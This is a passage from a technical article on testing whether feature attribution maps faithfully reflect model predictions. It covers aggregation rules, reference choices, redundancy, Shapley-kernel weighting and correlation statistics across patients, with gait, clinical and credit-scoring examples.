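Changing the rule moved gradient times input from nearly the bottom of the ranking to the top. It made almost no difference for the absolute gradient, which has no negative values to cancel the positive ones. For the first two methods, the positive and negative values within a word probably cancelled almost completely in the mean, leaving a small remainder that varied from one language to the next.

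The L2 norm may mostly pick up stable features of the words, such as how strongly the network responds to them in general, which would help little in predicting what happens when one of them changes. Layer activation, which records the network's internal values without regard to its answer, came second with 0.70, while occlusion, whose attributions are themselves prediction drops, scored only 0.15. These results therefore don't show that the L2 norm makes maps more faithful.

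Arras and colleagues tested ten rules for a smaller aggregation problem, combining the attributions for each pixel's three colour values. Their network answered questions about computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. It answered 98.2 percent of simple questions like this correctly. Because the answer depends on one object, they expected a good map to concentrate there, and measured this in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of all attribution that falls on the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the N highest-valued pixels that fall on the object, where N is the number of pixels in the object.

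Squared L2 norms gave the best mass accuracy. For rank accuracy, the best rule for every method was the largest absolute value among the three colours. Squaring can raise mass accuracy because it shrinks faint attributions relative to strong ones. Suppose that in one of the network's 128 by 128 pixel images, an object covers 100 pixels with attributions of 1, and the other 16,284 pixels have attributions of 0.01. Without squaring, the object has 38 percent of the total. Squaring turns 0.01 into 0.0001, and the object's share rises to 98 percent. The ranking of the pixels stays the same, so rank accuracy wouldn't change.

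In a replacement test, the comparison between aggregation rules also depends on the correlation coefficient. If a map has no negative values, squaring its aggregated values would leave Spearman's coefficient unchanged but could change Pearson's substantially, particularly if one variable has a much larger value than the others. A claim that one rule is better than another therefore needs to name the coefficient used.

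The mean appears in a test that is closer to replacing whole curves. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) adapted Ancona and colleagues' test, which removes random sets of features. They split each image into segments and removed sets of segments instead of sets of pixels. They kept the number of sets at 100 per image, which is a tiny sample of the possible sets of pixels in a 224 by 224 image but a more representative sample of the possible sets of segments. As they expected, the results on large images were less noisy.

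Gevaert and colleagues describe a segment's attribution as the average over its pixels, but their formula averages the absolute values. In the gait example, the hip's mean is 0.33 and its mean absolute value is 1. Pearson's coefficient for the whole map is 1.00 when segments are scored by the mean and 0.73 when they are scored by the mean absolute value. Both versions also give a large segment no more weight than a small one with the same average, even though removing the large one changes more pixels. For a complete map with segments of unequal size, the sum would be the natural choice.

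### What medical studies choose

Clinical papers often aggregate maps to rank variables by importance, without running a replacement test. Kapur, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport*, for models that forecast whether a critically ill child's breathing or circulation will deteriorate in the next 15 minutes of a transfer between hospitals. They used the absolute values of integrated gradients because a vital sign can raise the predicted risk at one moment and lower it at another. They argue that adding signed values would let these influences cancel and make the vital sign look less important than it is.

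The argument holds if importance means how much the model's output responds to a vital sign over time. It doesn't hold for the replacement test, because opposite effects cancel when the whole curve is replaced. If a blood-pressure curve raises the risk score by 2 in its first half and lowers it by 2 in its second, replacing the whole curve doesn't change an additive model's score.

Summing absolute values also favours variables with many measurements. The children's monitors recorded vital signs every second, so a 15-minute window has up to 900 readings of heart rate but only one value for age. Kapur and colleagues found that vital signs contributed more to the predictions than fixed characteristics. The number of readings could exaggerate this difference, but there is independent support for it. A model for respiratory deterioration that used only vital signs reached an AUROC of 0.846, compared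 with 0.669 for one that used only fixed characteristics.

Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, put the steps in a different order. Their model uses data from the first 12 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient will later need dialysis or a similar treatment for kidney failure. They summed each variable's signed attributions over the 12 hours, took the absolute value of the total and then averaged over patients.

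If a blood test contributes 0.5 in each of six hours and −0.5 in each of the other six, taking absolute values before adding gives 6. Adding first gives 0, which is also how far an additive model's score would fall if the whole series were replaced. Mamandipoor and colleagues add first and then take the absolute value, so their method agrees better with replacing a whole variable. However, the absolute value removes the direction of the total, which lowered the coefficient for a perfect map in the earlier example where the patient's pelvis was evidence against disease. This may be acceptable for ranking variables over a whole cohort, but a test on one patient should use the signed sum.

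Taking the maximum can also hide negative evidence. If the pelvis contributes −0.5, −0.5 and 0, the maximum is 0, which suggests that the pelvis had no effect on the prediction. One remedy is to take the value furthest from zero and keep its sign, which gives −0.5.

For brain scans, the 99th percentile within each region is a compromise between the sum and the maximum. The maximum tends to grow with the size of a region even when the map contains only noise, because more voxels make an extreme value more likely. With normally distributed noise, the highest of 100 values averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 averages about 3.9. The 99th percentile is close to 2.3 for any large region.

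However, the percentile can miss small lesions. A lesion of 50 voxels covers half a percent of a 10,000-voxel region, so the 99th percentile would be nearly the same with or without the lesion. The percentile also doesn't remove errors that cover a lot of tissue. Siegel and colleagues found that LRP often highlighted broad areas on both sides of the brain when the network's information came from a single small structure. Artefacts that large would raise the percentile as well as the sum.

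Another way to avoid aggregation is to replace single values, as in the CT study of brain haemorrhages. But Gevaert and colleagues point out that removing one pixel removes very little information while its neighbours are intact. Replacing single time points of a knee curve has the same drawback.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Aggregation is one of several choices that can change the result. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) points out that faithfulness measures have at least three settings that the evaluator chooses, and often more, which makes them easier to manipulate than some other ways of evaluating explanations. For example, a laboratory choosing among three kinds of replacement, five aggregation rules, two scores and two correlation coefficients could run 60 versions of the test.

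Choosing among aggregation rules can inflate the correlation even when nobody intends to cheat. With four variables, a map unrelated to the model still reaches a Spearman's coefficient of at least 0.8 in 4 of the 24 possible orders (17 percent). If someone tried three rules that gave unrelated orders and kept the best result, the chance would rise to 42 percent. Aggregation rules often give similar orders, so the chance would be lower in practice, but it would still exceed 17 percent unless the rules always agreed.

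Arras and colleagues chose the best of their ten rules for each attribution method and each measure after seeing the results. They disclosed this, and it is defensible in a benchmark meant to measure how well each method can do. They also note that ordinary users have no such benchmark to tune against. This applies to a hospital checking whether its own maps are faithful, so it should choose the rule before computing any correlations.

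The signed sum should be the default for integrated gradients or Shapley values computed against the same healthy reference, because it is the only rule in the first table that equals the drop whenever the variables don't interact. For other methods, the choice of rule needs its own justification. *Signal or noise* compared 12 attribution methods on 90 networks for reading ECGs, and explains that their maps differ because the methods are designed to measure different quantities, so there is little reason to expect one rule to suit them all. A laboratory could, for example, specify the sum for integrated gradients and the maximum for Grad-CAM, and record its reasons.

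The laboratory should then report the results for the other rules too, because differences between them are informative. A high coefficient with the sum and a low one with the maximum suggests that contributions of opposite sign cancel within a curve, or that many small contributions add up. The reverse pattern suggests noise, or a map that marks more of the curve than the model uses. To check whether the map marks too much, the laboratory can replace only the stretch around the map's highest value, blending the replacement smoothly into the patient's curve, and then replace only the rest. If the model responds to the peak alone, the first replacement should lower the score until the next-highest part of the curve determines it, and the second should hardly change the score.

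## Does the test favour some attribution methods by construction?

Occlusion that replaces whole curves gives one number per variable, so it needs no aggregation rule. That number is how far the score falls when healthy values replace the patient's, which is also the definition of the prediction drop. With the same healthy reference and the same score, the attributions and the drops are therefore identical, and Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are both exactly 1. Unless all the drops are equal, this happens for any model and any patient, even if the spliced recordings are unlike anything in the model's training data.

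Ancona and colleagues describe such guarantees with a property they call Sensitivity-*n*. A method has this property if removing any set of *n* features changes the output by the sum of their attributions. Single-feature occlusion has it by construction for *n* = 1. Integrated gradients has it when *n* is the total number of features, which is the same as completeness.

A coefficient of 1 for occlusion is therefore not evidence that it explains the model better than other methods. Arras and colleagues suggest that tests which alter pixels should ideally include, as benchmarks, a random order of the pixels and the best order a brute-force search can find. They relate the brute-force order to occlusion. A laboratory could likewise report occlusion as the upper limit and a random map as the lower limit, and leave both out of the comparison between methods.

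The guarantee fails if the map and the test replace different things. The earlier model multiplies ten knee values, each of which is 1 for the patient and 0 for the reference. Occluding the time points one at a time gives each an attribution of 1, so they sum to 10, but replacing the whole knee curve lowers the score by only 1. A hip curve that adds 5 to the score would rank below the knee, although replacing it lowers the score five times as much.

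Using one healthy donor for the occlusion map and another for the test also removes the guarantee. The correlation then measures how well the drops in the model's prediction agree between the two donors, which is a more realistic benchmark for other maps than a correlation of 1.

### Maps that share the test's reference

Integrated gradients and Shapley values also have an advantage, though a weaker one, when they use the test's healthy reference. As the previous section showed, their attributions for the replaced variables then add up to the drop in the model's prediction if the variables don't interact. This isn't guaranteed for a method with a different reference, even if the model is linear, as in the earlier example of gradient times input and the tilted pelvis.

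Sarpong and Commey show how much the reference matters when variables interact. In the earlier product of *x*₁ and *x*₂, each variable gets one half because the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), integrated gradients gives 0 to *x*₁ and 1 to *x*₂, because only *x*₂ differs from the reference.

This could easily happen with healthy donors. Suppose *x*₁ is slow walking, *x*₂ is a stiff knee and *x*₃ is a stiff ankle, and the logit is *x*₁*x*₂ + 0.3*x*₃. The patient has all three problems, so each value is 1. A healthy donor who walks briskly has values (0, 0, 0), and one who walks slowly has (1, 0, 0).

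| | Slow walking | Knee | Ankle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, brisk donor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients, slow donor | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Drops, brisk donor | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Drops, slow donor | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

If the test uses the slow donor, Pearson's coefficient is 1.00 for the slow donor's map and 0.23 for the brisk donor's. These values are swapped if the test uses the brisk donor. Both maps are complete and describe the same model and patient, so the coefficients differ only because each map compares the patient with a different donor.

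In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this for infidelity, which uses squared error instead of correlation. Several well-known attribution methods each get the best possible infidelity score for some way of changing the input.

| Change to the input | Map with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| All values move to the reference together | Any complete map |
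| One value changes by a tiny amount | Gradient |
| One value becomes zero | Occlusion |
| Random sets become zero, with the weights that define Shapley values | Shapley values |

In every row except the gradient's, the best map gives an effect per unit of change, and multiplying that effect by the size of the change gives the attributions. Knowing how a test changes the input is therefore sometimes enough to predict which method will score best before running the model.

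One can also fit a map to the test directly. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, take a weighted average of maps from several methods and choose the weights for each prediction to minimise infidelity on a sample of altered inputs. They prove that, with enough samples, the result comes close to the best weighted average. One would therefore expect the map to have low infidelity, which is little evidence of how it would do on another criterion.

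Decker and colleagues also measured stability, meaning how little a map changes when slight noise is added to the image. For four of five image networks, the maps tuned for infidelity were less stable than a plain average of the same methods' maps. On MobileNetV2, the average change was 0.792 for the tuned maps and 0.586 for the plain average. The benefit of tuning therefore didn't carry over to stability on those four networks. An unstable map can still be faithful, so these results don't count against the tuned maps as explanations.

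### When either of two variables is enough

Sharing a reference doesn't always help. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ measure how abnormal the left and right knees are, *x*₃ does the same for an ankle, and the model's score is

*s* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂) + 0.4*x*₃

The patient's values are (1, 1, 1) and the healthy reference values are (0, 0, 0). The first knee to switch from healthy to abnormal adds 1 to the score and the second adds nothing, so each knee has a Shapley value of 0.5. The ankle's is 0.4.

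Replacing only one knee's data leaves the score unchanged, because the other knee is still fully abnormal. The table compares the Shapley values with the drops in score from replacing single variables and pairs.

| Replaced | Sum of Shapley values | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Left knee | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right knee | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ankle | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both knees | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Left knee and ankle | 0.9 | 0.4 |
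| Right knee and ankle | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Pearson's coefficient is −1.00 over the three single variables and +1.00 over the three pairs. The occlusion map, (0, 0, 0.4), scores +1.00 when the test replaces single variables and −1.00 when it replaces pairs.

No map could have a positive correlation in both tests. With single variables, the correlation is positive only if the ankle's attribution is higher than the average of the two knees'. With pairs, it is positive only if the ankle's attribution is lower than that average, because a pair's sum is the total minus the attribution of the variable left out.

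Integrated gradients can split the attribution between redundant variables differently from Shapley values. If the right knee's value is 0.9 instead of 1, the left knee has the larger value all along the line from reference to patient. Integrated gradients then assigns 1 to the left knee and 0 to the right, while the Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.45. Replacing one joint at a time lowers the prediction by 0.1 for the left knee, 0 for the right knee and 0.4 for the ankle. Pearson's correlation between the attributions and these drops is therefore 0.13 for integrated gradients and −0.58 for Shapley values, although both methods are correct by their own definitions.

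Redundancy is probably common in clinical recordings. For example, many diseases affect both knees. In a standard 12-lead ECG, lead II is the sum of leads I and III, and three other leads are also simple combinations of leads I and III. Replacing lead II with a healthy recording therefore leaves enough information in the other leads to reconstruct the original.

However, correlated variables don't always cause this problem. If both knees were equally stiff in every training case, the larger of the two values would always equal their average, and the network could learn either rule. A model that uses the average has single drops of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which equal the Shapley values.

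Running the model once more, on the complete healthy reference, can help detect variables that don't act separately. In the example, replacing variables one at a time lowers the score by a total of only 0.4, but replacing them all at once lowers it by 1.4. A total well below the full drop suggests redundancy, while a total well above it suggests variables that matter only in combination, like the factors of a product. The two effects can cancel in a model that has both, so a matching total doesn't prove that the variables act separately.

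### What the size of the set changes

Replacing one variable at a time shows how far the score would fall if only that variable were healthy and the others stayed abnormal. Replacing all but one shows how much evidence of disease the remaining variable provides in an otherwise healthy recording. With three variables, replacing pairs does this, which is why the two knees look important in that test. Replacing sets of intermediate size combines the two measurements. Replacing everything gives only one drop, so a correlation can't be calculated, but it can still show whether the map is complete.

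Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with occlusion on a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high attributions to the background in the middle of the digit, but occlusion didn't. They then removed pixels from highest to lowest attribution in each map. Occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels integrated gradients seemed to find the more relevant ones. They suggest that removing any single pixel in the middle has little effect, but removing several together has a larger one. Across all their experiments, occlusion's correlation with the output changes fell steadily as the sets of removed features grew.

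Bhatt and colleagues' tests on a sepsis model show how much set size can matter in medical data. When they replaced ten features at a time with zeros, DeepLIFT came first with 0.84. With twenty features, it fell to 0.43, and integrated gradients came first with 0.68. The plain gradient came last in that test, with 0.28, but it came first, with 0.63, when they replaced the twenty features with training averages. A different method came first for each of the four combinations of set size and baseline.

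### Loan refusals and the Shapley kernel

We can avoid choosing a set size by using every size and giving each a weight. Shanklin and colleagues used such weights to obtain the result mentioned earlier, that a variant of the faithfulness correlation ranks notices to rejected loan applicants in the same order as Shapley values do. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for choosing the reasons in these notices, which was developed at Wells Fargo.

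Suppose there are *m* factors, and the notice names the *k* factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues evaluate a possible notice by drawing random groups of factors and replacing them with the approved applicant's values. Let *D* be such a group, *d* the number of factors in it, and Δ(*D*) the drop in the log-odds. Their score for the notice is the correlation between Δ(*D*) and the share of the notice's factors that belong to *D*. A notice therefore scores well if replacing more of its factors goes with larger drops. The probability of drawing *D* is proportional to

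1 / [ C(*m*, *d*) · *d* · (*m* − *d*) ]

where C(*m*, *d*) is the number of groups of size *d*. This weighting is known as the Shapley kernel, and it favours very small and very large groups. With six factors, groups of one and groups of five each get 26 percent of the total weight, groups of two and of four get 16 percent each, and groups of three get 15 percent.

The proof that this correlation ranks notices in the same order as the Shapley values has five steps:

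1. Start from the rejected applicant's data instead of the reference, and replace the factors in random order. The Shapley value of factor *g* is the average extra drop from replacing it, φ_g = Σ *w*_d [Δ(*D* and *g*) − Δ(*D*)]. The sum runs over all groups *D* without *g*, and *w*_d = *d*!(*m* − *d* − 1)!/*m*! is the probability that exactly the factors in *D* come before *g*.
2. Collect the terms for each group. Δ(*D*) has the coefficient *w*_(d−1) if *D* contains *g*, and −*w*_d if it doesn't.
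3. The difference between these two coefficients is *w*_(d−1) + *w*_d = *m* / [C(*m*, *d*) · *d* · (*m* − *d*)], which is proportional to the Shapley kernel. Everything else is the same for all factors. So φ_g equals a positive constant times the kernel-weighted average of Δ(*D*) · 1(*g* in *D*), plus another constant. Here 1(*g* in *D*) is 1 if the group contains *g* and 0 otherwise.
4. Average this over the *k* factors in the notice. Their mean Shapley value is then a positive constant times the average of Δ(*D*) multiplied by the share of the notice's factors in *D*, plus a constant.
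5. To turn this average product into a correlation, subtract the product of the two means and divide by the two standard deviations. The kernel depends only on the size of the group, so these quantities are the same for every notice of length *k*, and the order of the notices doesn't change.

The model with the two knees can serve as a check. With three variables, the kernel gives all six groups in the table equal weight. If a notice could list only one variable, the correlation would be 0.30 for either knee and 0.10 for the ankle. The Shapley values give the same order, with 0.5 for each knee and 0.4 for the ankle. Ranking by single drops would put the ankle first.

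The equivalence concerns lists of reasons, not the usual faithfulness correlation between summed attributions and drops. That correlation also favours Shapley values when the test weights the sets in this way. Over the six groups in the table, Pearson's coefficient is 0.71 for the Shapley values and 0.10 for occlusion. A linear regression of the drops on the replaced variables shows that no map could exceed 0.71 here, so judging the result against a maximum of 1 would be misleading.

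Shanklin and colleagues don't think the equivalence shows whether the notices list the right reasons. They imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for enquiries, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The ordinary test, which replaces one feature at a time, would give these Shapley values a Pearson coefficient of −0.75.

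Single drops don't solve the problem in general, as Shanklin and colleagues also point out. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the two knees, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so single drops give neither factor any credit.

### Testing redundant variables together

Nair and colleagues treat strongly correlated variables as one, and illustrate this with simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers. For one rejected applicant, the largest contributions to the log-odds were 1.850 for the number of overdue accounts, 1.712 for the total amount overdue, and 1.565 for the age of the applicant's oldest credit account. A rejection notice giving the top two reasons would have described the same problem twice. After they combined three measures of missed payments into one factor, that factor contributed 4.476 and the age of the oldest account came second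 with 1.785.

The three measures' separate contributions add up to 4.546, slightly more than the 4.476 for the combined factor. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the Shapley value of a block of inputs need not equal the sum of the individual inputs' Shapley values. A laboratory that replaces whole gait curves should therefore compute Shapley values by switching whole curves, rather than adding up values for single time points. The two approaches agree if the curves don't interact.

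In the knee example, treating both knees as one variable gives Shapley values of 1.0 and 0.4, which equal the drops. But combining left and right joints reduces six gait curves to three variables, and a correlation over three points is unreliable. Combining them also hides any difference between the two sides, which may be what the clinician wants to know.

Testing several set sizes keeps the curves separate. Six curves form only 62 sets that include at least one curve but not all six. Running the model once with each set replaced, once on the original recording and once on the full reference takes 64 runs, which is also enough to compute exact Shapley values. Reporting a coefficient for each set size is better than pooling them, because a pooled coefficient would hide a change from −1 to +1 like the one in the example.

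### Different references and legitimate agreement

Another remedy is to use one reference for the map and a different one for the test. A laboratory can divide its healthy donors at random into two groups, using one for the map and the other for the test. The map and the test both still compare the patient with healthy people, but matching the quirks of a particular donor no longer raises a map's score. If the map instead uses zeros and the test uses healthy donors, a low correlation may only mean that the two comparisons differ, as with the brisk and slow donors.

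Dividing the donors doesn't remove the advantage of occlusion or of any other method that makes nearly the same calculation as the test, and arguably it shouldn't. A clinician may want to know how far the score would fall if one curve were healthy. The drop answers that question, so a method that computes it deserves a high mark. With only six curves, occlusion takes little compute, and there is little need for another method to estimate the same six numbers. Other maps are useful because they also show which part of the stride matters, but the correlation over whole curves doesn't test this.

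This defence depends on choosing the right comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* argues that, in lending, contributions that add up exactly account for the chosen comparison but don't show that the reference was appropriate. Nair and colleagues' illustration used a reference applicant with a 1.6 percent probability of default, although the cut-off for approval was 25 percent. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference closer to the cut-off, since the notice should explain where the applicant fell short of approval rather than how they differ from an excellent customer.

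For a patient, the equivalent would be a donor whom the model only just classifies as healthy. Using such a donor helps explain why the model classifies this patient's gait as pathological, while using an average healthy donor helps explain how the gait differs from normal walking. Neither choice makes the test neutral between attribution methods. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) acknowledges that any way of altering the input biases the evaluation, and presents its scores as measures of faithfulness under one specific protocol. A gait laboratory can do the same by reporting the donors, the set sizes and the map's reference with every correlation coefficient.

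## How should correlations be computed and combined across patients?

A single patient's coefficient is computed from very few numbers, one pair for each variable. With four variables, a coefficient must be about 0.95 or higher, or -0.95 or lower, to reach the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, because unrelated lists of numbers produce coefficients that extreme 5 percent of the time. The thresholds below assume normally distributed values.

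| Variables | 5 percent threshold | Chance that unrelated lists reach 0.8 in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.950 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.811 | 6% |
| 12 | 0.576 | 0.2% |

The map in the worked example was perfect, but its coefficient for drops in probability was 0.95, right at the threshold for four variables.

The threshold is so high because two unrelated lists of four numbers often correlate strongly by chance. Pearson's coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows after subtracting each list's mean. Four numbers with a mean of zero can vary in only three independent ways, so the arrows lie in three-dimensional space, where random arrows often point in similar directions. For unrelated, normally distributed values, every coefficient from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so 5 percent lie beyond ±0.95. With twelve variables, the arrows lie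 in eleven dimensions, where random arrows are usually close to perpendicular.

These thresholds also count each variable as separate evidence. If a patient's left and right sides move almost identically, six gait curves provide about as much evidence as three, and the threshold should be much higher than 0.811.

### Permutation tests and random maps

A permutation test doesn't assume normally distributed values. It shuffles the patient's attributions among the variables and recomputes the coefficient for every possible order, or for a large random sample of orders. The p-value is the share of orders whose coefficient is at least as high as the real map's. Four variables have 24 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 4.2 percent. With three variables it is 17 percent, so a single patient can't give a significant result at the 5 percent level.

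Averaging the correlation coefficients over patients makes it much easier to tell whether the attribution maps do better than chance. To estimate what chance would produce, one can shuffle the attributions within each patient, average the resulting coefficients over all patients, and repeat this several thousand times. With four variables and 20 patients, unrelated maps would reach an average above about 0.21 only 5 percent of the time. An average of 0.25 would therefore show that the maps contain some information about the model, but not that they are good.

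Shuffling the aggregated attributions can miss a increase in correlation that comes from the aggregation itself. In the earlier example with regions of 10 to 80 pixels, a map with the same value everywhere had a coefficient of 0.99 because larger regions had larger sums. To detect such an effect, one can draw a random positive value for every pixel and sum the values within each region, as for the real map.

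Comparisons with random explanations are common. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 15 studies that tested whether explanations differed significantly from random or naive ones. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), which evaluates explanations in climate science, converts results, including faithfulness correlations, into skill scores relative to a random map.

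The baseline matters even more for measures on which a random map doesn't score zero. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested maps for networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They set pixels to zero in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's score, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.486 for one convolutional network and 0.544 for another, no better than random orders of the pixels, which scored 0.498 and 0.508. For a transformer, maps built from its attention weights scored 0.221, compared with 0.480 for a random order.

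For the first convolutional network, Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left whatever the defect. A fixed map like this could easily beat a random one in a gait test. If the knee has the largest drop in most patients, a map that always highlights the knee will have a good average coefficient. A stricter baseline gives each patient another patient's map. If the swapped maps do just as well, the test has detected no patient-specific information in the original maps.

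Scoring a random map can also show that a test is weak. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that one existing measure failed to separate random pixel selections from real attribution methods. A poor result on such a measure is weak evidence about the map's quality.

### When one drop is much larger than the rest

One large drop can make Pearson's coefficient look more conclusive than it is. The map in the first section that matched one large drop but reversed the order of the other five had a coefficient of 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.811. Yet the permutation test gives a p-value of 17 percent, because one shuffle in six pairs the largest attribution with the largest drop, and all of these shuffles have a coefficient at least as high as the real map's. Removing the variable with the large drop changes the map's coefficient from 0.99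 to −1.00.

Spearman's coefficient limits the influence of any one drop, but it gives weight to differences too small to matter. Suppose the drops in the logit are 2 for one variable, 1 for another, and 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for the remaining four. A map that ranks the first two correctly can have a coefficient anywhere from 0.43 to 1.00, depending only on how it orders the last four. Using a different healthy donor might reverse the order of those four drops.

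Reporting both coefficients is therefore worthwhile, as is recalculating Pearson's without the largest drop. With so few variables, a plot of the attributions against the drops takes little space and usually shows why the coefficients differ.

### One correlation per patient or one for all patients

A study with many patients can compute a correlation coefficient for each patient and average the coefficients, or pool all the variables from all the patients and compute one coefficient. Pooling gives many more data points, but it can reverse the result.

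| Patient | Attributions | Drops | Pearson's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −1.00 |
| B | 11, 12, 13 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 | −1.00 |
| A and B pooled | all six | all six | 0.95 |

Both maps rank the variables in exactly the wrong order. The pooled coefficient is high because patient B has larger attributions and larger drops than patient A for every variable. In the pooled data, the mean attribution is 7 and the mean drop is 0.7, so A's values are all below average and B's are all above. Each variable therefore adds a positive product to the sum in Pearson's formula. Spearman's coefficient doesn't solve the problem, since it is still 0.54 for the pooled data.

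Differences like this between patients are likely in practice, because attributions that satisfy completeness tend to be larger for patients with high scores, whose drops also tend to be larger. If a map gave each variable the patient's average attribution, 2 for each of A's variables and 12 for each of B's, it would contain no information about which variable matters, but the pooled coefficient would rise to 0.99.

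Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, identified this risk in a study of language models' explanations of their own answers. They changed or removed one piece of information at a time in a question, such as a patient's age or symptoms, and measured how much the model's answers changed. They then correlated these effects with how often the explanations implied that each piece had influenced the answer. They defined faithfulness for a dataset as the average of the questions' coefficients. They rejected pooling because the pooled coefficient could be high even if the explanations ranked the influences wrongly within every question, as long as both measures were larger for some questions than for others.

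Matton and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups disappears or reverses within each group. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found an example when it compared language models' confidence in their answers with how much those answers depended on the models' written reasoning. The average absolute correlation was 0.47 between languages but only 0.06 within them.

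Averaging over patients before computing a correlation can also hide errors in individual patients' maps. Suppose the drops for the knee, hip and ankle are 3, 1 and 0 in one patient and 1, 3 and 0 in another, and each patient's attributions equal the drops exactly. If the two maps were accidentally swapped, each patient's coefficient would be only 0.14. But the average attributions and the average drops would both still be 2, 2 and 0, for a coefficient of 1.00.

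*Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes a way to use all the data without confusing differences between patients with differences within each patient. The method fits a line to each patient's data, with the same slope for every patient but a different intercept. This is equivalent to subtracting each patient's mean from the attributions and from the drops before computing Pearson's coefficient over all the data. For patients A and B, the result is −1.00, the correct value.

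Repeated-measures correlation requires attributions on a comparable scale across patients. Suppose two patients both have attributions of 1, 2 and 3, but one has drops of 1, 2 and 3 and the other has drops of 10, 20 and 30. Each patient's coefficient is 1.00, but the repeated-measures correlation is 0.77. If a method satisfies completeness, its attributions should match the size of the drops, so the lower value is informative. It is an unfair test of Grad-CAM if the software rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, as it often does. Averaging the patients' separate coefficients is a better default because it gives every patient equal weight and ignores scale.

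The separate coefficients are still imprecise. Matton and colleagues address this with a hierarchical model, which estimates all the questions' coefficients together and assumes they are similar, so the estimate for a question with little data also draws on data from the others. Even so, for a heart attack question containing five pieces of information, they estimated a coefficient of 0.95 for GPT-3.5, with a 90 percent credible interval from 0.43 to 1.00.

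### When there is no correlation to compute

As Shanklin and colleagues point out, Pearson's coefficient is defined only if both the attributions and the drops vary. If the score stays the same no matter which curve is replaced, the formula divides by zero. This can happen when variables are redundant, or when the donor moves much like the patient.

Drops that are only close to zero are more likely to mislead, because the software still returns a coefficient. Drops of 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0001 give the same coefficient as drops of 3, 2 and 1, although the first three may be just noise. A laboratory can set a minimum for the largest drop before looking at any coefficients. The patient-to-patient swaps described earlier give a sensible minimum, since they show how much the score changes when the disease stays in the recording.

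Leaving out patients who have no correlation coefficient can greatly change the average. If 60 of 100 patients have an average coefficient of 0.8 and the other 40 have none, the average is 0.8 without those 40 and 0.48 if they count as zero. A patient should count as zero if the drops in the prediction vary but the map gives every variable the same attribution, because the map has failed to distinguish the variables. If the drops don't vary, there is nothing to compare the map with, so it is better to leave the patient out and report how many such patients there were.

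### Which patients to include

The choice of patients can also determine which of two models seems to have more faithful maps. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two identical networks to detect a dangerously long QT interval in ECG images of single heartbeats. The QT interval is the time the heart's main chambers take to activate and recover electrically. One network received ordinary black-and-white traces, and the other received the same traces with the area under the QT interval filled with colours that indicated the risk.

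Hutchinson and colleagues then applied both networks to people with epilepsy from UK Biobank, a large health database. At the first visit, the network with colour detected 85 of 125 at-risk heartbeats, while the other detected 23. To measure faithfulness, they altered the regions that each map marked as important and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. This measure isn't a correlation, and the replacements didn't come from healthy people.

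The maps for the colour network looked much more faithful than those for the other network. With occlusion, the medians were 0.818 and −0.630. With Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, they were 0.617 and −0.116. But faithfulness closely followed the colour network's predicted risk, with a Spearman's coefficient of 0.91 to 0.96 across methods. For Guided Backpropagation, the median was 0.698 for the at-risk heartbeats that the colour network detected and −0.092 for those it missed.

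When Hutchinson and colleagues compared only the 20 heartbeats that both networks had classified correctly, the colour network's advantage in faithfulness disappeared, and it reversed for three methods, including integrated gradients. They therefore attribute much of the original difference in faithfulness to the colour network's better detection. Twenty heartbeats are too few to rule out a small remaining advantage, but the full comparison can't establish one. In the same 20 heartbeats, the colour network's maps still focused more on the QT region and changed less when the input changed slightly for six of seven methods.

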